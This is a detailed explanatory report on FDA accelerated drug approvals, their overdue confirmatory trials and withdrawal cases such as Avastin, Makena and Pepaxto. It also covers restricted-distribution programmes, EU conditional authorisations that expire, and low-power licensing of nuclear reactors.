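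The 54% figure best measures how often companies break their original promise, because it includes trials that finished late. The inspector general's count better shows how many drugs had overdue evidence at one moment. They made up about one in eight of all accelerated approvals ever granted. A count based on revised deadlines mainly reflects how willing the FDA was to change them.

The inspector general also estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. That money wasn't necessarily wasted, since some of the drugs may work.

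Even a completed confirmatory trial may not show whether patients are better off. In *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, which covered approvals from 2012 to 2017, all the confirmatory trials for 23 of 38 drugs used surrogate endpoints again. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 cancer indications that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. The agency had converted 51 of them to ordinary approval by November 2024, but only 25 of those had evidence that patients lived longer.

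Longer survival is hard to prove because patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug once their disease gets worse. This narrows the difference between the groups and can hide a real gain. But a patient who hears that a trial has "confirmed" a drug's benefit would probably assume more than the evidence supports.

### Why the trials ran late

A drug is harder to study once it is on sale, because patients who can get it from a doctor have little reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else. When the FDA approved pralatrexate for a rare lymphoma in 2009, no confirmatory trial was under way. Doctors began using the drug as part of standard care, which made recruitment increasingly difficult, and the company had not worked out what dose to test in combination with other drugs. Another manufacturer took over the drug in 2019. The FDA has now agreed on a new trial,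 which should finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

The companies that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that starting the confirmatory trial before approval helps recruitment, and a 2022 law lets the FDA require it. That can be difficult for a small company that needs an approval to pay for the trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company had planned to fund its confirmatory research by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive when the drug was approved.

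Delay can also be profitable, for the reasons given in the previous section. Insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they suspect some companies of delaying results that would show their drug doesn't work. Company representatives acknowledged the incentive but said the vast majority of firms act in good faith. These views come from only 15 interviews and don't measure how often companies stall.

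Some statistical evidence also suggests deliberate stalling, but it is ambiguous. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite research linking late trials to drugs that had little clinical benefit or raised safety concerns when the FDA approved them. Deliberate stalling would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if nobody stalled, because a small benefit takes a larger and longer trial to detect.

Some of the deadlines were unrealistic from the start. In cancer, trials that confirmed a benefit took a median of 3.1 years, according to FDA figures in Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion*, and the median deadline in the data from Deshmukh and colleagues was 3.5 years. That left a typical trial about five months to spare. For drugs treating non-cancerous blood disorders, the median deadline was only 2.5 years, and 13 of the 14 trials due were late. Those 13 trials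 account for most of the difference between the late rate for cancer trials, which was 46%, and the rate for all other trials, which was 15 out of 16.

Other deadlines were so long that they hardly constrained the company. Biogen, for example, had nine years to finish its trial of aducanumab, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*.

Companies also had good reasons for some delays. Of the 12 revised deadlines that Beakes-Read and colleagues examined, three moved because of COVID-19 and two because the trial depended on another study that was late. In four cancer trials, patients' disease progressed more slowly than expected, so collecting enough data took longer.

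Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays". The FDA's main threat was to withdraw the drug from the market, which would also harm patients if the drug worked. Eteplirsen's maker, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug ten years after approval. In November 2025, the company published confirmatory results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients taking them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on a placebo, but Sarepta still planned to seek full approval.

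Insurers have sometimes made demands that the FDA did not. Medicare tied its coverage of aducanumab and similar Alzheimer's drugs to the collection of further clinical data. Independence Blue Cross, a private insurer, announced it would not cover any drug for the first 18 months after its accelerated approval. This policy saves money on drugs that don't work, but it also undermines the purpose of early approval by keeping patients from drugs that do.

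### What patients gained

Some patients would have died waiting for full evidence. Accelerated approval made early HIV drugs available sooner, as well as imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck estimates that accelerated approval made pembrolizumab (Keytruda), a cancer immunotherapy, available about three years sooner than ordinary approval would have. The drug's value is well established, and it significantly improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma.

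Naci and colleagues estimated how many people on Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, used each cancer drug before the FDA made a final decision on it. They then used survival results from trials to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on standard treatment. They estimated that about 179,000 people got early access and gained roughly 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months each.

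The gains were uneven. Melanoma patients gained an average of about 19 months of life, but breast cancer patients gained less than three weeks. Three approvals produced 68% of the total gain, while 41 of the 90 indications produced none. About 17% of patients took a drug for a use that the company later withdrew. The extra cost to Medicare was about $20.1 billion, or $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts commonly consider $100,000 to $150,000 a reasonable price for a year in good health. Melanoma drugs were well below that range at about $26,000, and breast cancer drugs were far above it at $4.5 million. The model set the gain to zero where survival data didn't exist, so it may understate the benefit.

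Beakes-Read and colleagues argue that a few disappointing drugs are to be expected when approval is faster, and that critics have generalised from a small number of bad cases. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted half of all accelerated approvals to regular approval, and companies or the FDA had withdrawn only 12%. The authors worked for a drug company, but the basic counts come from public FDA records. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also found wide support for the pathway in their interviews, partly because people feared a worse system in which companies would have to show only that a drug was safe.

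Cancer drugs have the better record. The average time from accelerated to full approval fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, according to an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. Some of that improvement may disappear when the slowest trials of recent drugs finish and raise the average. But cancer researchers have advantages, including an extensive trial network and outcomes, such as tumour growth, that they can measure fairly quickly.

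Defenders of the pathway can also point out that a drug may benefit patients even if the company hasn't finished the studies it promised. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covered 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had converted to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still awaiting a decision. Of those with a final decision, 77% had converted, so a patient taking a cancer drug with an unfinished trial could reasonably expect it to receive full approval eventually.

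That expectation should weaken as the wait gets longer. Conversions in the same study took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawals 3.8, so the drugs still waiting after several years are a worse group than the original one. In the breast cancer data from Naci and colleagues, indications that extended survival reached a final decision after 16 months on average, while those that didn't took 36. As a result, most of the breast cancer patients who got early access received drugs that did not help them live longer.

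## How does the FDA withdraw an accelerated approval, and did the 2022 reform help?

The FDA very rarely withdraws an accelerated approval without the company's consent. The lawyers Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, counted three such cases by February 2024, 31 years after the pathway began. Companies gave up nearly all the other withdrawn approvals themselves. Congress simplified the procedure in December 2022. The first case under the new procedure moved quickly once it formally began, but the FDA had taken more than two years to reach that point.

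### The procedure before the reform

Under the FDA's 1992 rule, one part of the agency argued for withdrawal and another part decided. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, describes the main steps:

1. The FDA's drug centre, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), sends the company a notice that explains why it wants to withdraw the approval and offers a hearing.
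2. The company has 15 days to request the hearing and another 30 days to submit its evidence.
3. If the FDA grants the request, a presiding officer runs a public hearing. Both sides present their case, and an advisory committee of outside experts questions them and gives its advice.
4. The FDA commissioner makes the final decision.

The company can keep selling the drug until the last step of the withdrawal process. Preparing for a hearing took months and resembled a lawsuit, with many filings about evidence, according to Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

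A failed confirmatory trial didn't guarantee withdrawal either. Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw an approval when the trial fails, so a company could admit the failure and still argue that its drug should stay on sale while it ran another trial. FDA's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab* (2011) made that argument one of the issues for the agency's first withdrawal hearing.

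### Avastin and Makena

That hearing was about Avastin, the brand name of bevacizumab. In February 2008, the FDA gave Genentech accelerated approval to sell Avastin for some patients with metastatic breast cancer, alongside the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. Two other breast cancer trials of Avastin were already under way, and the FDA agreed they could serve as the confirmatory trials.

Genentech submitted the results in November 2009, and CDER concluded that they did not verify a benefit. CDER took 13 months to propose withdrawal, on 16 December 2010. The hearing followed in June 2011, and the commissioner withdrew the breast cancer approval on 18 November, according to a notice from FDA (2012). Avastin kept its approvals for other cancers.

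The advisory committee voted 12 to 1 for removal before the hearing and 6 to 0 at the hearing, as The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision* reported. But the confirmatory trials had combined Avastin with chemotherapy drugs other than paclitaxel, so Genentech asked to keep its approval while it ran a new trial with paclitaxel.

Makena took much longer to withdraw. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 to reduce the risk of preterm birth in women who had already had one. The original trial had found fewer early births but had not shown that the babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and found no significant effect on early births or the babies' health.

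Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* (2019) reported that by October 2019 the failure was public and an advisory committee was about to discuss it. CDER proposed withdrawal a year later, on 5 October 2020, and the company requested a hearing within nine days. The FDA did not grant the request until 18 August 2021. The acting commissioner had to hand the case to another official because she had worked on it earlier.

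Witten, the presiding officer, then spent about a year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions for the committee and finding suitable experts for it. The hearing lasted three days in October 2022. The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its eight generic versions on 6 April 2023, according to FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023).

All this happened even though both sides agreed that the confirmatory trial had not verified a benefit. Covis, which had bought Makena's previous owner, argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and that the earlier positive trial still counted as evidence. CDER looked for groups of women in whom the drug worked and found none. The committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence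 as a whole did not show that Makena worked.

### Midodrine, neither confirmed nor withdrawn

The FDA approved midodrine on 6 September 1996 for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. Two months earlier, the plans for the confirmatory studies were still drafts, according to the FDA's *Ongoing* list of accelerated approvals not yet converted to full approval.

In August 2007, the FDA warned manufacturers that it could withdraw midodrine's approval if they didn't submit the studies (FDA Law Blog, *Is FDA Poised to Withdraw the First Subpart H Approval?*). Three years later, it formally proposed withdrawal because the manufacturers had not completed the studies with due diligence (Karst, 2010, *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals*). This was the agency's first such notice for an accelerated approval, and it came months before the one for Avastin.

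Shire, which made the brand-name version, planned to stop selling it but then decided to contest the FDA's proposal. Patients and doctors told the FDA they believed the drug worked, and a spokesperson promised continued access while the company collected data, according to BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update*. In December 2011, Shire announced a deal to run more trials, which would make a hearing unnecessary (Shire, 2011). The FDA put its proposal on hold two months later, according to the drug reference Skyscape.

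The FDA's list gives March 2015 as the due date for midodrine's final study report. In 2019, Pink Sheet reported that the drug was still on sale even though follow-up studies had failed to confirm a benefit. Midodrine was approved in 1996 and remains on the FDA's list, which includes approvals as recent as November 2025.

Generic versions of midodrine were on sale by 2007, so Shire would have paid for trials that also helped its competitors. The FDA backed down from withdrawing the drug after patients objected. Midodrine may well help them, but the accelerated approval has not produced the evidence to show it.

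### What Congress changed

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which became law on 29 December 2022, made five main changes. The first three are described by Al-Faruque (2024), in *Accelerated approval*, and the fourth by Tobolowsky and Butler:

1. The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards.
2. The FDA must set the conditions for the trial by the date of approval. These can include enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date.
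3. Companies must report on their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports.
4. A company facing withdrawal gets an explanation, a written appeal, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a public comment period. It can demand an advisory committee meeting only if no committee has already considered the issues.
5. Failing to conduct a required study with due diligence is a prohibited act, which exposes the company to legal action even if its drug stays on the market.

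The fourth change would have helped with Makena, because a committee had already considered the failed trial in 2019. Under the new rules, Covis might have had no right to the second committee meeting, which took so long to arrange. FDORA did not apply to withdrawals already in progress, so the Makena case finished under the old procedure.

The last change addresses the problem midodrine exposed. A company has more reason to believe a regulator's threat if carrying it out would penalise the company without harming the patients who use its drug. How useful the change is depends on what counts as due diligence. The FDA's rules have used the phrase since 1992 without defining it, according to legal commentary cited in *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a report by IntuitionLabs, a vendor to the drug industry.

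FDORA also left the FDA with a lot of discretion. The agency does not have to insist on an early trial or withdraw a drug whose trial fails. The law sets no deadlines for the steps of a withdrawal, so the FDA can still take a long time to complete one.

### Pepaxto, the first test

On 26 February 2021, the FDA approved Pepaxto for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had already tried at least four treatments. The agency relied on how often the cancer responded in 97 patients, with no comparison group. By then, a confirmatory trial of 495 patients was nearly finished, and the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, submitted the first results only ten weeks later.

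The trial did not show that Pepaxto delayed disease progression. Median survival was also about five months shorter with Pepaxto than with the comparison drug. The estimated risk of death was 10% higher, but the margin of error ran from 15% lower to 44% higher, so the trial did not prove that Pepaxto shortened lives. Oncopeptides reanalysed the data, departing from the agreed plan by reclassifying 29 patients in the comparison group, and claimed that Pepaxto delayed progression by 1.9 months.

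In October 2021, Oncopeptides asked the FDA to withdraw Pepaxto's approval, six days before an advisory committee was due to discuss the drug. The FDA cancelled the meeting, but the company changed its mind in January 2022. The committee met that September and voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks for these patients. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024) gives this history.

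CDER proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023, when FDORA was already in force. Oncopeptides appealed in August and presented its case on 2 October to Peter Marks, who headed a different FDA centre and had no part in the proposal. Marks withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024, 231 days after the proposal and nearly five months after hearing the company's case.

Marks told Pink Sheet that the new procedure needed at most a tweak. But Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre, said the agency had held more than 60 meetings about this one drug and questioned whether that was a sensible use of government resources.

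A comparison of the three forced withdrawals shows that the formal procedure is only part of the delay. Makena's first and last figures are minimums because they are measured from October 2019, when Pink Sheet reported the failure.

| Approval | Failed trial to proposal | Proposal to withdrawal | Failed trial to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin for breast cancer | 13 months | 11 months | 24 months |
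| Makena | At least 11 months | 30 months | At least 41 months |
| Pepaxto | 26 months | 7½ months | 33½ months |

Pepaxto had the shortest formal procedure, but its approval lasted longer after the bad results than Avastin's did under the old rules. The company's change of mind accounts for about 11 months of this, the time between the cancelled committee meeting and the one that took place. After the committee's 14 to 2 vote, CDER took more than nine months to propose withdrawing the approval. Pepaxto never returned to the market after October 2021, so the later delay probably exposed few patients to it. Makena stayed on the market while its withdrawal was pending.

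Average withdrawal times can be misleading because the count often starts at the original approval. Measured this way, the three cases took 3.7, 12.2 and 3.0 years, or 6.3 years on average. Roughly half of that time had passed before anyone knew that the confirmatory trials had failed, and faster hearings couldn't have shortened that part.

### How much was due to the law?

Withdrawals had become much more common before Congress passed FDORA. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis in *Lancet Oncology* that counted 23 withdrawn cancer indications by April 2023, 17 of them in the previous three years. FDORA was in force for only the last four months of those three years.

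The FDA's cancer centre had changed its approach before the 2022 reform. In April 2021, it asked an advisory committee to review six uses of cancer immunotherapies whose confirmatory trials had not verified a benefit. FDA officials called approvals that stayed in place after a failed trial "dangling". Four companies had given up approvals for other uses before the committee met. The centre also set up Project Confirm, a public database that lists every accelerated approval for cancer and whether anyone has verified its benefit.

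This worked without any new legal power, probably because a public vote on a failed drug is embarrassing and the companies had limited losses at stake. The immunotherapies had other approved uses, whereas Makena's owner stood to lose the whole product. This can't be the full explanation, since Genentech fought to keep Avastin's breast cancer indication even though the drug had other uses.

Withdrawals have continued since the reform. Biogen gave up aducanumab, its Alzheimer's drug, in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so whether the drug helps patients will probably remain unknown. Ocaliva, a liver drug, lost its approval in November 2025, nine years after the FDA granted it. According to IntuitionLabs' reading of the FDA's tables, Xpovio lost its approval for a type of lymphoma on 30 April 2026, and Tazverik lost both of its approved uses on 22 June 2026.

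Tazverik's required confirmatory trial found an increased rate of new blood cancers among patients taking the drug, but not until about six years after the first approval. These withdrawals are hard to credit to FDORA, since the FDA was already securing similar ones before 2023.

The FDA still gives companies second chances. When it refused full approval for the lung cancer drug Lumakras, it let the accelerated approval stand and required another confirmatory trial, due by February 2028. Genentech asked for much the same thing in 2011, and the FDA refused. Another trial can be the right choice if the first was uninformative, but a company that expects a second chance has less reason to worry about failing the first trial.

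### Pressure before approval

FDORA's effect on the start of trials looks more promising. In 2023, 10 of the 11 new products that received accelerated approval had confirmatory trials under way or complete, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. Pink Sheet credits the law with forcing companies to plan these trials earlier.

The law can't have caused much of the 2023 result, though. It was only days old when the year began, and companies usually need far longer to design a large trial and start enrolling patients. Some of the ten would surely have had trials under way without it. A comparison with earlier years would help, but it would still be hard to separate the law's effect from that of the pressure the FDA's cancer centre was already applying.

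The individual cases are better evidence that early trials matter. Avastin's confirmatory trials were under way when the FDA approved it for breast cancer, and the results arrived 21 months later. Pepaxto's results arrived ten weeks after approval. Midodrine's studies were still draft plans shortly before its approval, and 29 years later the drug still didn't have full approval. Three cases can't prove that early trials matter, but they are consistent with pralatrexate's recruitment delays and with companies' incentive to stall once a drug is earning money.

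The evidence therefore suggests that requiring a study to be under way before approval is a better way to get it done than relying on penalties afterwards. But this doesn't ensure that an approval is withdrawn quickly if the results are bad. Avastin and Pepaxto both had prompt trials, and their approvals still lasted two years or more after those trials failed. If the approvals had carried an expiry date, Genentech and Oncopeptides would have needed the FDA to renew them.

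## How do drug regulators limit who may use a product, and for how long?

An accelerated approval normally puts no limit on which doctors may prescribe a drug, and it never expires. Regulators use both kinds of limit elsewhere. The FDA allows some dangerous drugs only for registered patients. These restrictions control access tightly, but the agency has struggled to show that they prevent harm. The European Union grants some approvals for one year at a time, and its authorities have nearly always renewed them.

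### A prescription with a gatekeeper

Since 2008, the FDA has required a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for some drugs whose risks might otherwise outweigh their benefits. The manufacturer runs the programme, and the FDA approves its rules. Not every REMS restricts access. Of the roughly 75 in force in late 2014, 36 only gave out information, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. The other 39 also required doctors or clinics to get certified and take further precautions.

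Thalidomide shows how tight the restrictions can be. Doctors prescribed it widely around 1960, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. It also works against a complication of leprosy and a blood cancer, so the FDA allows it under strict controls. For a woman who could become pregnant, the programme has worked roughly like this:

1. Her doctor gets certified and agrees to follow the programme's rules.
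2. The doctor explains the danger and enrols her, and they both sign an agreement that covers contraception.
3. She has pregnancy tests before she starts the drug and regularly during treatment.
4. After a negative test, the doctor gets an authorisation number and prescribes at most four weeks' supply, with no refills.
5. A certified pharmacy checks the authorisation with the programme before it hands over the capsules.
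6. She needs another negative test and another authorisation for the next supply.

The patient's permission is provisional because it expires when her capsules run out. If anyone forgets a step, she gets no drug. According to FDA's *What's in a REMS?*, pharmacies in such programmes may have to check that the doctor is certified, the patient is enrolled and the laboratory test has been done. The restrictions can also cover distributors. FDA's *Background Materials for REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting* lists distributor enrolment forms among the tools for keeping a drug away from anyone outside the programme.

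### Why the FDA dropped the clozapine programme

Clozapine is for people with severe schizophrenia who still have symptoms on other medicines. It can cause severe neutropenia, a sometimes fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Regular blood tests can catch it early.

In September 2015, the FDA approved a single risk-management programme (REMS) for every version of clozapine, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine*. Doctors, pharmacies and patients all had to enrol, and the doctor had to report the patient's blood count before the pharmacy could dispense the drug. A missing report could therefore delay treatment even if the patient's blood count was normal. Such delays are serious for people who have already tried other drugs without success, some of whom are at risk of suicide. Patients and caregivers told an FDA hearing in November 2024 that the programme sometimes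 impeded access, though the FDA's announcement doesn't estimate how many people went without treatment.

The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to eliminate the main provisions of the clozapine REMS programme, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). The agency announced in February 2025 that it would stop expecting people to take part, and formally ended the programme on 13 June.

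Pharmacists no longer have to withhold clozapine if a patient's blood test result is missing. The drug had not become safer, but doctors understood its danger much better than they had when the FDA approved it in 1989, and training and guidelines had improved. FDA (2025) reviewed 20 years of data and concluded that the risk of neutropenia is highest in the first several months and never reaches zero. The FDA still tells doctors to test patients' blood on the schedule in the prescribing information.

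This seems a reasonable tradeoff if most doctors keep testing. It is hard to know how much of their good practice came from the programme, and some may become less careful without it. Restrictions, like approvals, can outlast their usefulness. The programme had no expiry date, so it continued until the FDA reviewed the evidence and decided to end it.

### Do the restrictions reduce harm?

In HHS OIG's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), the inspector general's staff reviewed assessments of 49 programmes and found that the FDA judged only seven to have met all their goals. Another 21 did not, and the results for the remaining 21 were unclear, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Commerce. Of the 19 programmes that restricted use, only one met all its goals.

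These results don't show that the other programmes failed to protect patients. Nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and the agency had no power to require it. The FDA also reviewed only one assessment within its 60-day target. HHS OIG recommended that the agency seek legal authority to enforce its assessment plans, and closed that recommendation as implemented only in March 2025, 12 years later.

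HHS OIG's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, a later review of two programmes for opioid painkillers, reached a similar result. It found that opioid prescribing had fallen, but poor data made it hard for the FDA to tell whether the programmes had worked.

Better reporting would help, but when a programme covers every patient who takes a drug, there is nobody outside it to compare them with. A regulator that wants to know whether a restriction works has to plan a comparison from the start, perhaps by introducing the restriction in some places before others, though few regulators would dare to do this with thalidomide.

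### The European approval that expires

Since 2006, the European Union has been able to grant conditional marketing authorisation to medicines with incomplete evidence if they treat serious or rare diseases or are needed in a public health emergency. The company must show that the benefits already appear to outweigh the risks, that it can probably supply the missing data, that the drug fills an unmet medical need, and that patients gain more from early access than they risk from the gaps in the evidence.

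An EU conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year. It comes with "specific obligations", which are mostly clinical studies with published deadlines. At least six months before the year ends, the company must apply for renewal and send an interim report on its obligations, as PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* explains. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then reviews the drug and advises the European Commission, which decides whether to renew. Once the company has supplied enough evidence, the Commission can convert the authorisation into a standard one.

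Under the rules that the European Commission (2006) adopted, a company that applies for renewal on time keeps its authorisation past the expiry date until the Commission decides. The authorisation lapses automatically only if the company doesn't apply.

The pathway's first decade looked successful in EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the 30 authorisations granted by June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations, after about four years on average, and 17 were still conditional. The other two were for pandemic flu vaccines, which companies had withdrawn for commercial reasons. The authorities had not revoked or suspended any of the 30.

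Estimates of how often obligations are late vary even more than for American trials. EMA reported that four of 57 completed obligations (7%) were more than a month late. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2019) examined 69 obligations from roughly the same period and found that companies submitted data late for 55%. *Characteristics and follow-up of postmarketing studies of conditionally authorized medicines* (2016) found that 17 of the 34 studies that researchers could follow up finished on time.

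As in America, much of the gap comes from extended deadlines. The EMA had extended the due date for 17 of its 57 completed obligations, and it measured lateness from the new date. Counting those extensions as delays would raise the share of late obligations from 7% to at least 30%. Some extensions had welcome reasons, such as patients living longer than expected.

### Europe and America compared

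*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher‐Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) provides the fairest comparison. It matched 21 uses of cancer drugs that had gone through a conditional route in Europe, the United States or both. European regulators made their decisions on these uses between 2009 and 2013, and the study checked what had happened by December 2018.

| | EU conditional authorisation | US accelerated approval |
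|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the sample | 10 | 15 |
| Converted to full approval | 5 | 13 |
| Obligations that were late | 61% | 40% |
| Median delay | 6 months | None |
| Approvals requiring a randomised trial | 5 | 13 |
| Obligations studying patients like those the approval covered | 87% | 59% |

The American companies finished sooner and ran more randomised trials, even though their approvals had no expiry date. But this comparison makes the FDA's record look slightly better than it was. In five cases the FDA released the company from an obligation, and the researchers counted these as fulfilled on time. More of the American trials also studied different patients, such as people at an earlier stage of treatment, so their results provided less evidence about the approved use.

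The samples are small, and only four of the 21 uses went through both conditional routes. One was brentuximab vedotin, a lymphoma drug. The FDA was satisfied with the results of one randomised trial, but the drug stayed conditional in Europe because other studies were two to five years late. The EMA had extended the deadline for one of these studies by five years because few patients had the disease. Europe's slower conversions therefore partly reflect the studies its regulators asked for.

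More recent cancer drugs that converted took about as long in Europe as in America. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 drugs until March 2025. Ten had converted, 14 were still conditional and two had been withdrawn. Based on the dates in the study, the ten conversions took about 2.5 years on average, compared with the 2.3 years given earlier for American cancer drugs since 2014. Both averages leave out drugs still waiting for a decision. With those included, the median time to conversion or withdrawal in Europe was about 4.5 years.

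Requiring a study seems to matter more than making the approval expire. Europe gave the leukaemia drug ponatinib a standard authorisation, while the FDA gave it accelerated approval and required a randomised trial. The trial stopped early because patients taking ponatinib had more adverse events. The drug temporarily left the American market and returned with a narrower approved use. European regulators reviewed the same evidence, which they had only because the FDA had required it, and decided that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

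### Has renewal become routine?

Judging by their authorisation dates, the 26 cancer drugs came up for renewal about 70 times in total. Only one, the multiple myeloma treatment belantamab mafodotin, lost its authorisation after EMA recommended against renewal. It left the European pathway in December 2023. Its US approval had no expiry date but ended earlier. The maker, GSK, began withdrawing the drug there in November 2022, at the FDA's request, after its confirmatory trial failed.

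Many of the renewals were probably correct. The last study for a typical drug in this group was due about four years after authorisation, so the early renewals came before there was much new evidence. Because renewal is annual, officials approve the same drug several times before the important results arrive, and by then renewal may have become a habit. The drug companies' European trade association has also complained of the "high administrative efforts" of annual renewal (EFPIA, 2015). The burden on regulators is growing too, since they granted 42 of the first 89 conditional authorisations in the four years to the end of 2023, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*.

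The reviews do give regulators a regular chance to change the terms. When new data cast doubt on the evidence for Vectibix, a bowel cancer drug, EMA used a renewal to require another trial. It used another renewal to relax the terms for Diacomit, an epilepsy drug, accepting observational data instead of a placebo-controlled trial after the group running the trial broke up.

Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, kept its European authorisation for more than eight years after EMA concluded that a required study had not confirmed its benefit. Europe authorised the drug in 2014. EMA reached its conclusion about the study in 2016, but recommended a new study instead of letting the authorisation lapse. Its committee first recommended against renewal in September 2023. The Commission asked the committee to reconsider and did not refuse renewal until March 2025, 18 months after that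 first recommendation. The FDA's formal withdrawal of Pepaxto took seven and a half months.

### What each design needs

Restricted distribution needs a gatekeeper who can identify the user, check the conditions and refuse to supply the product. Pharmacists can do this for thalidomide because they meet the patient or know where the capsules are going, and because each supply is small. They couldn't do it if patients could easily get the drug elsewhere. Trusted-user programmes for AI models give the same job to whoever controls the accounts. The gatekeeper also needs a quick way to correct mistakes, since a lost form can otherwise harm a clozapine patient as much as a bad blood result.

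An expiring approval works only if officials are willing to let it expire even when patients object, as midodrine patients did. Setting the expiry date shortly after the main study is due would help, so that officials make one serious decision with the results in front of them.

Even a well-timed expiry date works only if the regulator is willing to enforce it. If midodrine's American approval had needed renewing every year, its makers would have had to apply about 30 times by now. Judging by Europe's record on renewals, they would probably have succeeded nearly every time.

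## Why were nuclear reactors licensed to run at low power first?

Limiting a reactor to low power reduces the hazard itself, whereas restricting who may take thalidomide leaves the drug just as dangerous. An accident at a reactor that has only ever run at a few percent of full power is usually much smaller and slower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore often licensed a new reactor for low-power testing while it was still deciding whether to allow full power.

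### What low power changes

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and would do most of the harm if they escaped. They also keep producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction. This decay heat can melt the fuel if cooling fails, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

Decay heat depends on how much power the reactor has been producing. A reactor that has spent months at full power still produces roughly 1% of that power an hour after shutdown. If full power is 3,000 megawatts of heat, the remaining 30 megawatts can boil away almost 50 tonnes of water an hour. If the same reactor has never gone above 5% power, its decay heat can boil away at most about 2.5 tonnes an hour. Operators then have far longer to fix a broken pump, and a much smaller pump can keep the reactor cool. The reactor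 also contains less radioactive material that could escape. A month at 5% power creates about as many long-lived fission products as a day and a half at full power.

A reactor's operating history matters more here than its current power level. The Chernobyl reactor was running at about 6% of full power just before it exploded in 1986, but it had been in service for about two years and contained a huge stock of fission products. Its design was also unstable at low power, and its output surged far above the normal maximum within seconds. Low power makes accidents from lost cooling smaller and slower, but it doesn't by itself prevent a runaway chain reaction.

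Faults are also easier to repair after low-power running, because workers can reach parts that haven't become highly radioactive. The NRC's start-up testing guide, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), gives this as a reason to minimize power production while tests may still uncover faults in design or construction.

### The 1% and 5% rules

Every American power reactor that started up before 2023 went through two-step licensing. The company got a construction permit first, then applied for an operating licence as the plant neared completion. If opponents contested the licence, the hearing could outlast construction and leave a finished plant idle.

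Section 50.57(c) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuance of operating license*, lets a company ask in writing for a licence to begin testing the plant during such a hearing, at "not more than 1 percent of full power". The company can also ask for further operation short of full power.

The rule narrows what the NRC has to decide without lowering the standard. The NRC must still find that the plant is substantially complete and that there is reasonable assurance the licensed activities won't endanger the public. But those activities are much more limited at low power, and opponents can raise only objections relevant to them. If anyone opposes the request, the presiding officer must decide the disputed points before granting it.

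The 5% limit comes from section 50.47(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Emergency plans*. The NRC normally won't license a reactor until it finds that workable plans exist to protect people outside the plant. These plans generally cover about 10 miles around the plant for airborne radiation and 50 miles for contaminated food and water, and they usually need help from state and local governments. The NRC doesn't have to review these offsite plans before it licenses a plant to load fuel, or to run tests and training at up to 5% of rated thermal power. It must still find that the onsite plans are good enough, including arrangements to notify local authorities, call in outside help and treat injured workers.

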